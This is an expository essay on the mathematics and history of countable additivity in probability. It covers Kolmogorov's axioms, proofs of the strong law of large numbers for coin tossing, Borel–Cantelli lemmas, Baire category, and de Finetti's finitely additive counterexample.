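# Countable additivity, the law of large numbers, and whether events of probability zero can happen

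## How are probabilities given to an endless series of coin tosses?

Probability theory assigns numbers from 0 to 1 to events, with higher numbers for more likely events. Its standard modern form goes back to a short book that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. One axiom of this standard form, countable additivity, applies to any endless list of events, no two of which can happen together. According to the axiom, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Much of the theory of long-run behaviour depends on this axiom, including the strong law of large numbers. According to that law, the share of heads in endless tosses of a fair coin converges to one half with probability one.

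"With probability one" is weaker than "without exception". Logically, a coin tossed forever could land heads a few times and then tails on every later toss. No finite record of tosses would rule this out, yet the standard theory gives it probability zero. Some mathematicians and philosophers doubt the axiom behind this result, while others accept the axiom but disagree about whether an event of probability zero can happen. The mathematical model makes both disputes easier to follow.

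### The model

Nobody can toss a coin forever, so the model is an idealization. Each outcome is an endless sequence of heads and tails, such as HTTHHT… An event is a set of sequences that can be assigned a probability. For instance, "the second toss is heads" is the set of all sequences with an H in second place, and it happens if the coin produces a sequence in that set.

All the probabilities come from two assumptions. The coin is fair, so heads has probability 1/2 on every toss. The tosses are also independent, meaning that the probability of any combination of results on different tosses is the product of the probabilities of the individual results.

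Assuming that each toss is fair is not enough. In an exercise from MIT's lecture notes *Two Fundamental Probabilistic Models* (2018), a second coin always copies the first. Each coin still lands heads half the time, but heads followed by tails never occurs, whereas two independent coins give it probability 1/4. Checking independence two events at a time is not enough either. Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950), the English translation of his 1933 book, gives an example due to Sergei Bernstein that can be restated with coins. Two independent fair coins are tossed, and the three events are that the first is heads, that the second is heads, and that the two match. Any two of these happen together with probability 1/4, as the product rule requires. But all three also happen together with probability 1/4, whereas the rule requires 1/8. So the product rule has to hold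 for every finite set of tosses.

If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, any particular string of results for the first n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ. For example, HHT has probability 1/8, and any particular string of ten results has probability 1/1,024.

Many events depend only on the early tosses. We call an event finite-horizon if some fixed finite number of tosses, n, always settles whether it has happened. Its probability is the number of n-toss strings that make it happen, divided by 2ⁿ, the total number of such strings. For example, "exactly two heads in the first three tosses" happens on HHT, HTH and THH, so its probability is 3/8. Counting over the first five tosses gives the same answer, because each of the three strings has four continuations to length five, which makes 12 strings out of 32. *Coin tossing space*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian university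 NTNU, builds the endless model on this agreement between counts of different lengths.

For most of the events that make endless tossing interesting, no number of tosses fixed in advance is sure to settle whether they happen. The first toss may settle "at least one head", for example, but any fixed number of tosses might all be tails. The same is true of the event that the share of heads converges to one half, and of the event that there are only finitely many heads, meaning that every toss from some point onward is tails (including the case of no heads at all).

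### Why each single sequence gets zero

The probabilities of finite-horizon events limit the probability of any single endless sequence. The coin can produce a given sequence only if the first n tosses match that sequence, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. An event cannot be more probable than a larger event that includes it, so the probability of the whole sequence is at most 1/2, at most 1/4, at most 1/8, and so on. By the hundredth toss, this bound is below one in 10³⁰.

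So if the probability is a real number, it must be zero, because any positive real number is bigger than 1/2ⁿ once n is large enough. Some number systems also contain infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n, and the argument does not rule out an infinitesimal probability.

The argument needs neither an infinite sum nor countable additivity. It applies equally to every sequence, so all heads gets probability zero, as does any jumbled sequence, including whichever one the coin would actually produce.

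### Finite and countable additivity

The ceiling argument leans on the more modest of two addition rules. Finite additivity is the requirement that

P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B)

whenever A and B are mutually exclusive, that is, have no sequence in common. (A ∪ B is the event that A or B happens.) Applying the rule again and again extends it to three events, or to any finite number. It also yields the fact that a larger event is at least as probable as a smaller one inside it, since the larger event is the smaller one plus a remainder whose probability is not negative.

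Countable additivity is the same rule for an endless list of mutually exclusive events A₁, A₂, A₃, …:

P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃ ∪ …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

The right-hand side is the limit that the running totals approach as more terms go in.

Finite additivity already implies half of this equation. For every n, the union of the first n events has probability P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ), and the union of the whole list has at least that probability. So the infinite sum never exceeds the probability of the whole union. Countable additivity adds that the union has no probability beyond this sum.

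Let Aₙ be the event that the first head comes at toss n. Its probability is 1/2ⁿ, and the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is 1. The union of these events is "at least one head", so countable additivity gives that event probability 1. Finite additivity gives the same answer here, because the only sequence without a head is all tails, which already has probability zero. For some other infinite lists of disjoint events, finite additivity doesn't determine how much the probability of the union exceeds the sum of the individual probabilities.

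Countable additivity has an equivalent form, called continuity, which is often easier to check and which Kolmogorov chose as his axiom. Suppose that each of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … lies inside the one before, and that no sequence of tosses belongs to all of them. Continuity requires their probabilities to go to zero. For example, Aₙ could be the event "there is a head, but not in the first n tosses". No sequence belongs to every Aₙ, and the probability of Aₙ is 1/2ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

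Given finite additivity, each requirement implies the other. To get from continuity to countable additivity, take mutually exclusive events B₁, B₂, B₃, … with union B, and let Rₙ be what remains of B after removing the first n of them. Finite additivity gives

P(B) = P(B₁) + … + P(Bₙ) + P(Rₙ).

The remainders Rₙ shrink to the empty set, because each sequence in B belongs to exactly one of the listed events and leaves the remainder when that event is removed. By continuity, P(Rₙ) then tends to zero, and the equation becomes countable additivity. The surplus is the limit of P(Rₙ), so requiring continuity means requiring the surplus to be zero.

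To prove the other direction, we take events A₁, A₂, … that shrink to nothing, meaning that each contains the next and no sequence belongs to all of them. A₁ splits into layers: the sequences in A₁ but not A₂, those in A₂ but not A₃, and so on. Every sequence in A₁ falls into exactly one layer, so by countable additivity the probabilities of the layers add up to P(A₁). P(Aₙ) is the part of this sum from the n-th layer onward, which goes to zero as n grows because the whole sum is finite. MIT's *Probabilistic Models and Probability Measures* (2018) gives a slightly longer proof of the equivalence and a practical reason for wanting countable additivity, which is that the probability calculations anyone can carry out are severely limited without it.

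### From finite horizons to the rest

So far only finite-horizon events and single sequences have probabilities. The next step is to assign probabilities to events such as getting only finitely many heads. This step depends on the fact that countable additivity holds automatically among finite-horizon events.

The reason is that if A₁, A₂, A₃, … are nonempty finite-horizon events, each contained in the one before, then some infinite sequence of tosses belongs to all of them. The proof builds such a sequence toss by toss. A finite string of results is "live" if every Aₙ contains a sequence that begins with it.

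1. The empty string, with no tosses in it yet, is live, because every event contains at least one sequence.
2. A live string stays live after the addition of either H or T. Suppose neither worked. Then some event would contain no sequence beginning with the string plus H, and some event would contain none beginning with the string plus T. The smaller of these two events would contain no sequence beginning with the string at all, so the string would not have been live.
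3. Choosing a live continuation at every step, for ever, produces an endless sequence whose every opening stretch is live.
4. This sequence belongs to each event Aₘ. Some number k of tosses settles Aₘ, and Aₘ contains a sequence that agrees with the constructed one for k tosses. Later tosses make no difference to Aₘ, so it contains the constructed sequence too.

Topologists call the underlying property compactness. It implies that if a sequence of finite-horizon events shrinks to nothing, one of the events is already empty, and so are all later ones, so their probabilities are exactly zero. This establishes continuity, and therefore countable additivity. Equivalently, if a finite-horizon event is the union of infinitely many mutually exclusive finite-horizon events, all but finitely many of them are empty. The list "first head at toss 1, first head at toss 2, …" is not a counterexample, because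 its union has no finite horizon.

The proof does not depend on the coin being fair. *Construction of local structure maps for cellular automata* (2013) contains the general result that any finitely additive probability on events of this type extends uniquely to a countably additive one. The proof does use the fact that each toss has only two possible results, when it picks a live continuation. The corresponding claim is false if the experiments can be of any kind. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006), a history of the 1933 book, cites a counterexample that Erik Sparre Andersen and Børge Jessen found in 1948.

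The larger class of events is the smallest one that contains every finite-horizon event and is closed under taking the opposite of an event and forming the union of an endless list of events. A class closed under these two operations is called a σ-algebra. It contains each single sequence, the event that only finitely many heads occur, and the event that the share of heads converges to one half. By the extension theorem, usually named after Constantin Carathéodory, a probability that is countably additive on the finite-horizon events extends to exactly one countably additive probability on the larger class.

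Kolmogorov sketches how to find the new values. He covers an event with a list of finite-horizon events, endless if necessary, and adds up their probabilities. The total can be too large, because the listed events may overlap or include sequences outside the event being measured. He therefore considers all possible coverings and takes the greatest number that none of the totals falls below. Another exercise in MIT's notes on coin tossing applies this method to the event that every odd-numbered toss is tails. The single event "the first k odd-numbered tosses are tails" covers it and has probability 1/2ᵏ. Since k can be as large as anyone likes, the probability of the original event is zero. Yet the even-numbered tosses remain free, so this null event (an event of probability zero) has as many members as there are sequences altogether.

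Uniqueness also comes from continuity. If two countably additive probabilities agree on the finite-horizon events, they agree on the limit of any growing or shrinking list of such events, and then on limits of those. A standard theorem about classes of sets extends the agreement to the whole class. In particular, the values 1/2ⁿ determine the probability of getting only finitely many heads. Uniqueness fails without countable additivity, because many merely finitely additive probabilities also match the coin at every finite horizon.

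### Where additivity stops

For coin tossing, additivity cannot extend from endless lists to every collection of mutually exclusive events. Each sequence has probability zero, and a sum of zeros is zero, however many there are. But the coin is certain to produce some sequence, so all of them together have probability one. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) describes this as a union of "seemingly impossible" events that has probability one.

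Countable additivity avoids the contradiction because no endless list contains every sequence. For any list, taking the opposite of the first toss of the first sequence, the opposite of the second toss of the second sequence, and so on gives a sequence that is not on the list. Collections too large to list are called uncountable, and Lorig (2026), in *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes*, uses the strong law to warn students against adding probabilities over them. The event that the share of heads converges to one half has probability one, but each sequence in it has probability zero, so adding those probabilities would give zero.

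The larger class does not contain every set of sequences either, because some sets cannot have a probability when the coin is fair. For a fair coin, swapping heads and tails at some chosen tosses should not change any probability. Put two sequences in the same group if they differ at only finitely many tosses, and pick one representative from each group. Let A be the set of representatives. For each finite set of tosses, make a copy of A by swapping heads and tails at those tosses. There are only countably many finite sets of tosses, so the copies form an endless list. No two copies overlap, and together they contain every sequence, because every sequence differs from its representative at finitely many tosses. If A had a probability p, each copy would also have probability p, and countable additivity would give 1 = p + p + p + …. But this sum is zero if p is zero and infinite if p is positive,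 so A cannot have a probability.

Leaving A without a probability seems a small loss. Picking a representative from every group at once requires the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory under which such a selection exists even when nobody can describe a rule for making it. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, argues that a rational person may have no degree of belief about sets of this kind, because no observation or prediction could ever use them. Li relies partly on a 1970 theorem of Robert Solovay. Given a mild assumption about very large infinite sets, there is a consistent version of set theory, with a weaker choice principle, in which every set of real numbers has a well-defined measure. Li also considers keeping the axiom of choice and giving up countable additivity instead. This works for a random point on a circle, where the same difficulty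 arises, because a probability that is only finitely additive can be defined for every set and remain unchanged by every rotation, but the Banach-Tarski theorem shows that it fails on the surface of a sphere.

### Where the sixth axiom came from

Émile Borel brought countable additivity into probability in 1909, in the paper that first stated the strong law for coin tossing. He described the law geometrically. If heads is written as 1 and tails as 0, a sequence of tosses becomes the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1. The sequences that begin 011 fill the interval from 3/8 to 1/2, whose length, 1/8, equals their probability. Borel could have proved the law from the theory of length, but according to Shafer and Vovk he chose not to because he was reluctant to assume countable additivity for probabilities. He saw nothing absurd in countably many zeros adding up to something positive,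 and preferred to argue through limits of finite cases. His proof had gaps, which Faber in 1910 and Felix Hausdorff in 1914 avoided by using measure theory. Francesco Paolo Cantelli rediscovered the law in 1916 and 1917 and extended it from coin tosses to averages of bounded random quantities. In 1923 Hugo Steinhaus included countable additivity in an explicit set of axioms for endless bets on red and black.

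The ingredients were familiar by the time of Kolmogorov's book. His first five axioms include finite additivity, which he motivates by frequencies. If two incompatible events happen m₁ and m₂ times in n trials, then one or other of them happens m₁ + m₂ times, so it is natural for probabilities to add as well. Continuity is the sixth axiom, and Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, points out that the derivation from frequencies does not cover it. Kolmogorov himself wrote that it is "almost impossible to elucidate its empirical meaning", because any observable process involves only finitely many events, and among finitely many events the sixth axiom follows from the other five. He "arbitrarily" restricted himself to models that satisfy it because the restriction had proved expedient in many kinds of research. Maurice Fréchet and Bruno de Finetti had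 argued in print in 1930 over whether the axiom is justified, but Kolmogorov offered no argument on either side.

He also acknowledged that the events the extension theorem adds are in general "merely ideal events to which nothing corresponds in the outside world", even when the original events are observable. He thought them harmless because a calculation that uses ideal events to find the probability of an observable one will not conflict with experience. The event that only finitely many tosses land heads is ideal in this sense, because no finite number of tosses could confirm or refute it.

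## Why does the law of large numbers give finitely many heads probability zero?

The strong law of large numbers implies that getting only finitely many heads has probability zero, but a direct proof takes only a few lines. The direct proof uses countable additivity exactly once, which makes it easy to see what the axiom contributes.

### The direct proof

If a sequence contains only finitely many heads, then after some toss it contains none. For any given N, the event "no heads after toss N" can happen only if the next k tosses are all tails, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. This holds for every k, so the event has probability zero, for the same reason that a single sequence does. The event contains 2ᴺ sequences instead of one because the first N tosses can land either way.

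"Finitely many heads" is the union of these events over N = 0, 1, 2, and so on. They overlap, since each contains the one before, and countable additivity applies to mutually exclusive events. So sort the sequences by the position of their last head. Let L₀ be the event that there are no heads at all, and let Lₙ be the event that the last head comes at toss n. Every sequence with finitely many heads belongs to exactly one of these events. Each Lₙ lies inside "no heads after toss n", so its probability is zero, and countable additivity gives

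P(finitely many heads) = P(L₀) + P(L₁) + P(L₂) + … = 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0.

Only this last line needs countable additivity. With finite additivity alone, the probability that the last head comes within the first million tosses, or the first 10¹⁰⁰, is still zero. But the union of all the Lₙ might have a probability greater than the sum of their probabilities. Vovk gives an extreme example, an only finitely additive probability for an infinite sequence of trials in which each trial has probability zero of success but the probability of at least one success is one.

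The proof hardly depends on the coin being fair. Suppose the tosses are independent but toss n lands heads with its own probability pₙ. The probability of no heads from toss N + 1 to toss N + k is then

(1 − pₙ₊₁)(1 − pₙ₊₂)…(1 − pₙ₊ₖ), with n = N.

Because 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, this product is at most e raised to minus the sum of those k probabilities. If the sum grows without limit as k grows, the product goes to zero, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. So if independent events have probabilities with an infinite sum, then almost surely infinitely many of them happen. This general result is the second Borel–Cantelli lemma. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University prove it this way, by bounding the probability of each event "none from the i-th onward" with finite products and then taking the union over i.

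For a fair coin, the probabilities of heads add up to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …, which is infinite. More surprisingly, a coin that lands heads with probability 1/n on toss n also almost surely lands heads infinitely often. The expected number of heads in the first million tosses is only about 14, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is also infinite. This reasoning can fail if the tosses aren't independent. If every toss copies a first fair toss, the probabilities of heads still have an infinite sum, but the probability of infinitely many heads is 1/2.

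### What the strong law adds

If a sequence has only h heads in total, its share of heads after n tosses is at most h/n, which goes to 0 as n grows. The share therefore doesn't converge to one half, so every sequence with finitely many heads is an exception to the strong law. The set of all exceptions is a null event, so the event of finitely many heads, which it contains, is null too.

The proof from the strong law is longer than the direct proof but covers many more sequences. The sequence HTTHTTHTT… has infinitely many heads, so the direct proof does not apply to it, but its share of heads tends to 1/3. A sequence with heads only at tosses 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on also has infinitely many heads, and its share tends to 0. The strong law shows that these sequences, together with all others whose share does not tend to 1/2, form a single event of probability zero. The law cannot hold for every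 sequence, and UC Davis' lecture notes *Laws of Large Numbers* give the simplest exception, a sequence of all heads, in which the share is always 1.

### Proving the strong law

A short proof goes back to Felix Hausdorff's 1914 textbook on set theory. Weitz (2021) presents and extends it in *Hausdorff's forgotten proof that almost all numbers are normal*.

Suppose each head scores +1 and each tail scores −1. The total score after n tosses, Sₙ, is the number of heads minus the number of tails. The share of heads is therefore 1/2 + Sₙ/(2n), which converges to 1/2 exactly when the average score Sₙ/n converges to 0.

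The proof needs a limit on how often Sₙ is large, and it gets one from the expected value of Sₙ⁴. Write X₁, X₂, … for the scores of the separate tosses. Multiplying out (X₁ + … + Xₙ)⁴ gives n⁴ products of four scores each. If a toss appears an odd number of times in a product, as X₂ does in X₁X₁X₁X₂, the product averages to zero, because that toss is as likely to be −1 as +1 whatever the others do. In the remaining products every toss appears an even number of times, so they always equal 1. There are two kinds:

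- One toss appears four times. There are n such products.
- Two different tosses appear twice each. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of tosses and six ways to arrange each pair, which makes 3n(n − 1) products.

The expected value of Sₙ⁴ is therefore n + 3n(n − 1) = 3n² − 2n. For two tosses, the score is +2 or −2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the average of S₂⁴ is 16/2 = 8, which matches the formula's 12 − 4. UC Davis makes the same count for more general scores. Hausdorff, whose method Weitz follows, obtained the formula by repeatedly differentiating a power of a sum.

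If heads and tails did not cancel, Sₙ⁴ would be as large as n⁴. Its average grows only like n², and this makes large average scores rare. Choose a tolerance ε, a small positive number. Whenever Sₙ/n is at least ε in size, Sₙ⁴ is at least ε⁴n⁴. If that happens with probability p, the average of Sₙ⁴ must be at least pε⁴n⁴. Hence

P(|Sₙ/n| ≥ ε) ≤ (3n² − 2n)/(ε⁴n⁴) ≤ 3/(n²ε⁴).

Everything up to this point concerns finite-horizon events and averages over finitely many strings of results, so countable additivity has played no part.

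We say that the sequence "misses" at toss n if |Sₙ/n| ≥ ε. The bounds on the probabilities of a miss at each toss add up to 3/ε⁴ times the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. That series sums to π²/6, about 1.645, so the probabilities of the misses have a finite sum.

This is the condition for the first Borel–Cantelli lemma: if the probabilities of A₁, A₂, A₃, … have a finite sum, then almost surely only finitely many of these events happen. To prove it, pick any m. If infinitely many of the events happen, at least one of them happens from the m-th onward, and the probability of that is at most

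P(Aₘ) + P(Aₘ₊₁) + P(Aₘ₊₂) + ….

This is what remains of a convergent series after removing its first m − 1 terms, so it goes to zero as m grows. The probability that infinitely many of the events happen is no larger than any of these remainders, so it is zero.

The lemma uses countable additivity to bound the probability of an infinite union of events by the sum of their probabilities. The events may overlap, but removing from each one the sequences that belong to an earlier event makes them mutually exclusive without changing their union or increasing any event's probability. By countable additivity, the probability of the union equals the sum of the trimmed events' probabilities, which is at most the original sum. Without countable additivity, the probability of the union could exceed the sum by a fixed amount, however small the sum becomes.

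The first lemma, unlike the second, doesn't require the events to be independent. The proof relies on this, because misses at neighbouring tosses are far from independent. If the share of heads is badly off after 1,000 tosses, it will be almost as badly off after 1,001.

So for each tolerance ε, the sequence almost surely misses only finitely often. The strong law requires this for all tolerances together. If Sₙ/n does not converge to 0, then it misses some tolerance infinitely often, and so also misses any smaller tolerance of the form 1/k infinitely often. The event that the strong law fails is therefore the union, over k = 1, 2, 3, …, of the events "infinitely many misses at tolerance 1/k". Each of these events has probability zero, so by a second use of countable additivity, their union does too. Using only the fractions 1/k keeps the union countable, as the axiom requires. *Laws of Large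 Numbers* (Whitt, 2012), lecture notes from Columbia University, links the proof to the axiom at the same two steps.

By similar reasoning, the pattern HH almost surely has a long-run frequency of 1/4, and any given pattern of k results almost surely has a long-run frequency of 1/2ᵏ. The exceptions for each pattern form a null event. There are only countably many finite patterns, so the union of these events is also null, and almost surely every finite pattern has its expected frequency. This result is stronger than the strong law, which the alternating sequence HTHTHT… satisfies even though it never contains HH.

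Some readers of Borel's geometric version of the law wondered what a set of points on a line had to do with probability. An appendix to *A fresh look at the notion of normality* (2020) includes a question from that controversy about whether a set has probability zero exactly when it has measure zero. For coin tossing, Steinhaus's axioms imply that it does.

### Why the square is too weak

A more familiar method uses the square of Sₙ instead of the fourth power. Of the n² products in Sₙ², only the n squares have a nonzero average, so the expected value of Sₙ² is n. The reasoning that led to the fourth-power bound now gives Chebyshev's inequality, P(|Sₙ/n| ≥ ε) ≤ 1/(nε²). The share of heads differs from one half by half of Sₙ/n, so in terms of the share the bound is

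P(share differs from 1/2 by at least ε) ≤ 1/(4nε²).

The bound goes to zero as n grows, but too slowly for the first Borel–Cantelli lemma to apply, because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.

A better lemma can't make up for this, because failures with probabilities of about 1/n can occur infinitely often. Whitt gives an example. Pick a random point on a circle of circumference 1, and lay arcs of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on around the circle, each starting where the last one ended. The n-th arc covers the point with probability 1/n, which tends to zero. But the total length of the arcs is infinite, so they keep going round the circle and cover every point infinitely often.

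Chebyshev's inequality can still lead to the strong law if we also limit how far the share of heads can move between certain tosses. At toss m², the bound is 1/(4m²ε²). These bounds have a finite sum, so the share at tosses 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on almost surely converges to one half. Only 2m tosses lie between m² and (m + 1)², and they can move the share by at most 2/m, so the share almost surely converges along the whole sequence too. MIT's *18.175 Lecture 9* includes a general theorem that if the probability of an error larger than ε goes to zero for every ε > 0, then some subsequence converges almost surely. The full sequence may still fail to converge, as the arcs show, but the 2/m limit rules this out for coin tosses.

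### The weak law

Chebyshev's inequality is enough to prove the weak law of large numbers. Under this law, for every tolerance ε, the probability that the share of heads after n tosses differs from one half by at least ε goes to zero as n grows. Jacob Bernoulli proved a theorem of this kind in a book published in 1713. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace the phrase "law of large numbers" to Siméon Denis Poisson in 1837 and the name "strong law" to Aleksandr Khinchin in 1928.

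The weak law concerns one toss number at a time. The share of heads is very probably close to one half after a million tosses, and the probability is higher still after a billion. The weak law leaves open whether a single endless sequence keeps straying from one half at ever rarer moments, as the arcs keep returning to the same point. The strong law excludes that, except on an event of probability zero. The weak law needs only finite additivity, because each of its probabilities is for an event that depends on finitely many tosses. It would make sense even without endless sequences, as a statement about longer and longer finite experiments.

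With countable additivity, however, the weak law is enough to give finitely many heads probability zero. For each m, consider the event that the share of heads is below 1/4 at every toss from toss m onward. For every n from m onward, this event is at most as probable as the share being below 1/4 after n tosses, and by the weak law that probability goes to zero as n grows. So the event has probability zero for each m. Any sequence with finitely many heads belongs to one of these events, because its share of heads eventually stays below 1/4. By countable additivity, the union of these events over all m also has probability zero. The result therefore doesn't require the strong law, but every proof so far has needed countable additivity.

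### A numerical example

How many tosses does it take before the share of heads can be trusted to stay within 0.01 of one half? The fourth-power bound gives an answer, but a very wasteful one. A sharper bound comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For a fair coin,

P(share after n tosses differs from 1/2 by at least t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

With t = 0.01, the right-hand side is 2e^(−0.0002n), which is about two in a million after 69,100 tosses. The share of heads is then within the tolerance if the number of heads is between 33,859 and 35,241.

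To cover all later tosses as well, add up the bounds from toss N onward. Each one is e^(−0.0002) times the one before, so they form a geometric series with the sum

2e^(−0.0002N)/(1 − e^(−0.0002)).

This falls to 0.01 when N is about 69,080, so with probability at least 99%, the share of heads stays within 0.01 of one half at every toss from about the 69,100th onward.

The three inequalities differ considerably in what they can guarantee. The table shows roughly how many tosses each requires for 99% confidence that the share of heads is within 0.01 of one half, either at one toss number chosen in advance or at every toss from there on.

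| Inequality | At one chosen toss | At every later toss too |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev (square) | 250,000 | no guarantee, because the sum is infinite |
| Fourth power | 43,300 | 1.9 billion |
| Hoeffding | 26,500 | 69,100 |

These are upper limits on what is needed. The fourth power is enough to prove the theorem because the proof requires only a finite sum, but it greatly overstates how long the share of heads takes to settle.

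### Every finite stretch and the whole endless tail

The 99% guarantee combines two claims that rest on different axioms. For any later toss M, such as the billionth, finite additivity implies that the probability of the share straying by at least 0.01 somewhere between toss 69,100 and toss M is at most the sum of finitely many of Hoeffding's bounds. That sum is below 1% however large M is. So for every finite stretch starting at toss 69,100, the probability that the share stays within the tolerance throughout is at least 99%.

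The other claim is that the share stays within the tolerance at all tosses from 69,100 onward. No finite number of tosses can confirm this. The event requires the share to stay within the tolerance from toss 69,100 to toss M, for every M. Finite additivity implies that its probability is no higher than the probability for any one of these finite stretches. But finite additivity would still allow the event to have probability zero even if every finite stretch had probability at least 99%. Countable additivity, in its form as continuity, rules this out because it makes the probability of the event equal to the limit of the probabilities for the finite stretches as M grows.

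Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, identifies this step in the early history of the strong law. Cantelli had proved a version for finite stretches of tosses. For any tolerance and any probability below one, there is a toss from which the share of heads stays within the tolerance over any given finite stretch, with at least that probability. De Finetti pointed out in 1930 that extending this claim to the endless tail requires exchanging a limit and a probability. Independence and the fixed chance of heads are consistent with this exchange but do not imply it, and he constructed probabilities that agree with the coin on every event decided by finitely many tosses but violate the strong law.

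The same distinction explains why the direct proof needs the axiom only at its last step. As k grows, the events "no heads in the k tosses after toss N" shrink towards "no heads after toss N". Finite additivity gives upper bounds on the probability of that event, and the bounds go to zero, so the probability is zero. "Finitely many heads" is the union of the events "no heads after toss N", which grow as N increases. Finite additivity gives only lower bounds on the probability of this union, and they are all zero, so they don't rule out any value.

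One can also avoid the difficulty by choosing a different definition of almost sure convergence. Shafer and Vovk describe a 1928 paper in which Kolmogorov worked with finite additivity and defined the probability that a random series converges as a limit of probabilities for finite stretches. If "the share almost surely converges" is defined in a similar way, only Cantelli's version needs to be proved. *The pointwise ergodic theorem on finitely additive spaces* (2025) applies this idea to a more general theorem about long-run averages. Several definitions of almost sure convergence are equivalent under countable additivity but not without it, and the paper argues that the theorem still holds under finite additivity alone if a suitable definition is chosen.

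### How large are the exceptions?

An event of probability zero can be small or large in other senses, and finitely many heads and the exceptions to the strong law differ in this respect.

The set of sequences with finitely many heads is countable because we can list them, starting with all tails, then the one sequence whose last head is at toss 1, the two whose last head is at toss 2, the four whose last head is at toss 3, and so on. This suggests another proof that the set is null, the coin version of a lemma in Weitz. We cover the first sequence on the list with the event that the opening tosses match it, using enough tosses to make the event's probability at most 1/2,000. We cover the next sequence in the same way with an event of probability at most 1/4,000, the next with one of at most 1/8,000, and so on. These probabilities add up to at most 1/1,000, and matching more tosses for each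 sequence makes the total as small as we like.

And yet the set has a member after every finite beginning, because tails from then on would complete a sequence with finitely many heads.

The exceptions to the strong law are much more numerous. They include every sequence in which the first two tosses in each group of three are tails and the third is free. The share of heads in such a sequence is never more than 1/3, so it can't converge to one half. The free tosses can form any endless sequence, so there are as many of these exceptions as there are sequences altogether, and no list contains them all. When Lorig defines almost sure convergence, he warns students that the exceptions may be uncountable even though their probability is zero.

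In 1899 the French mathematician René Baire introduced another notion of smallness, now standard, that doesn't use probability. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite beginning can be extended to a longer one that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is meager if it is a union of a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets, and comeager if its complement is meager. Mathematicians call a property typical, in this topological sense, if the sequences that have it form a comeager set.

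It makes sense to call meager sets small because no meager set contains every sequence. Given an endless list of nowhere dense sets, we can extend any finite beginning to exclude the first set, extend the result to exclude the second, and so on. The resulting endless sequence belongs to none of the sets. The same construction works for a finite list.

The set of sequences with finitely many heads has probability zero and is also meager, meaning that it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. There are only countably many such sequences, and the set containing any one of them is nowhere dense because any finite run of tosses can be extended so that it disagrees with that sequence.

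The sequences that satisfy the strong law have probability one, but they form a meager set. Let Cₘ be the set of sequences in which the share of heads is at least 1/4 at every toss from toss m onward. Every sequence that satisfies the strong law belongs to some Cₘ, because its share of heads converges to one half. Each Cₘ is nowhere dense, because we can add tails to any finite beginning until it is at least m tosses long and its share of heads is below 1/4. No sequence that starts this way is in Cₘ. The sequences that satisfy the strong law are therefore contained in a countable union of nowhere dense sets, which is meager, so the exceptions form a comeager set.

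By the strong law, the set of sequences whose share of heads converges to one half has probability one, but this set is meager. Its complement has probability zero but is comeager, so in the topological sense a typical sequence's share of heads does not converge to one half.

In a typical sequence, the share does not converge at all. For any target fraction between 0 and 1, any finite beginning can be continued so that the share comes as close to the target as desired. So the set of sequences whose share never comes within a given distance of the target after toss m is nowhere dense. There are countably many choices of fraction, distance 1/k and starting toss m, so a typical sequence avoids all these sets, and its share comes arbitrarily close to every value from 0 to 1 infinitely often. Aveni and Leonetti (2021), in *Most numbers are not normal*, prove a more general version that covers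 every number base and patterns of every length. They also show that, for each value, the share converges to it along a set of tosses whose proportion among all tosses so far does not tend to zero.

The two notions disagree because Baire's depends only on which continuations exist, not on how probable they are. If the coin were biased and landed heads one time in three, the strong law would give a limit of 1/3, and the set of sequences whose share of heads tends to 1/2 would have probability zero. The meager sets would not change. Now suppose a fair coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Bringing the share of heads below 1/4 with tails alone would take 1,001 more tosses. The probability of such a run is less than one in 10³⁰¹, but the proof that Cₘ is nowhere dense requires only that the run exists.

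## What happens to the law without countable additivity?

In 1930 de Finetti constructed a probability for endless coin tossing that agrees with the fair coin on every event determined by finitely many tosses, but gives probability one to getting only finitely many heads. According to Regazzini, who reconstructs the example in modern notation, it grew out of de Finetti's attempt in late 1929 to find the distribution of the integral of a random function as a limit of the distributions of finite sums. De Finetti realized that taking this limit might be valid for some of the probabilities that fit the finite data and invalid for others. The coin example is a simpler case of the same problem. The construction requires a whole number drawn at random with no number favoured, which is impossible under countable additivity.

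### A lottery over all the whole numbers

In a fair draw from tickets numbered 1 to n, the probability of a set of numbers is the share of tickets in that set. As n grows, the share of even numbers tends to 1/2, and the share of any single number, 1/n, tends to 0. Regazzini's infinite lottery uses these limits as its probabilities. They are finitely additive, because the limit of a sum of two shares is the sum of their limits, but not countably additive, because every number has probability zero although the draw is certain to produce a number.

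For some sets the share has no limit. One example, from Blackwell and Diaconis's *A Non-Measurable Tail Set* (1996), is the set of numbers whose first digit is 1. These make up exactly 1/9 of the numbers up to 9, up to 99 and up to 999, but 111 of the first 199 and 1,111 of the first 1,999, and the share keeps swinging between 1/9 and about 5/9. Finite additivity lets us give this set any probability from 1/9 to 5/9 and then extend the assignment to the remaining sets. De Finetti proved that such an extension always exists, but nobody can write one out in full. Blackwell and Diaconis describe the existence of a lottery defined on every set of numbers as very roughly equivalent to the axiom of choice, and complain that it gives "the illusion of a concrete useful construction".

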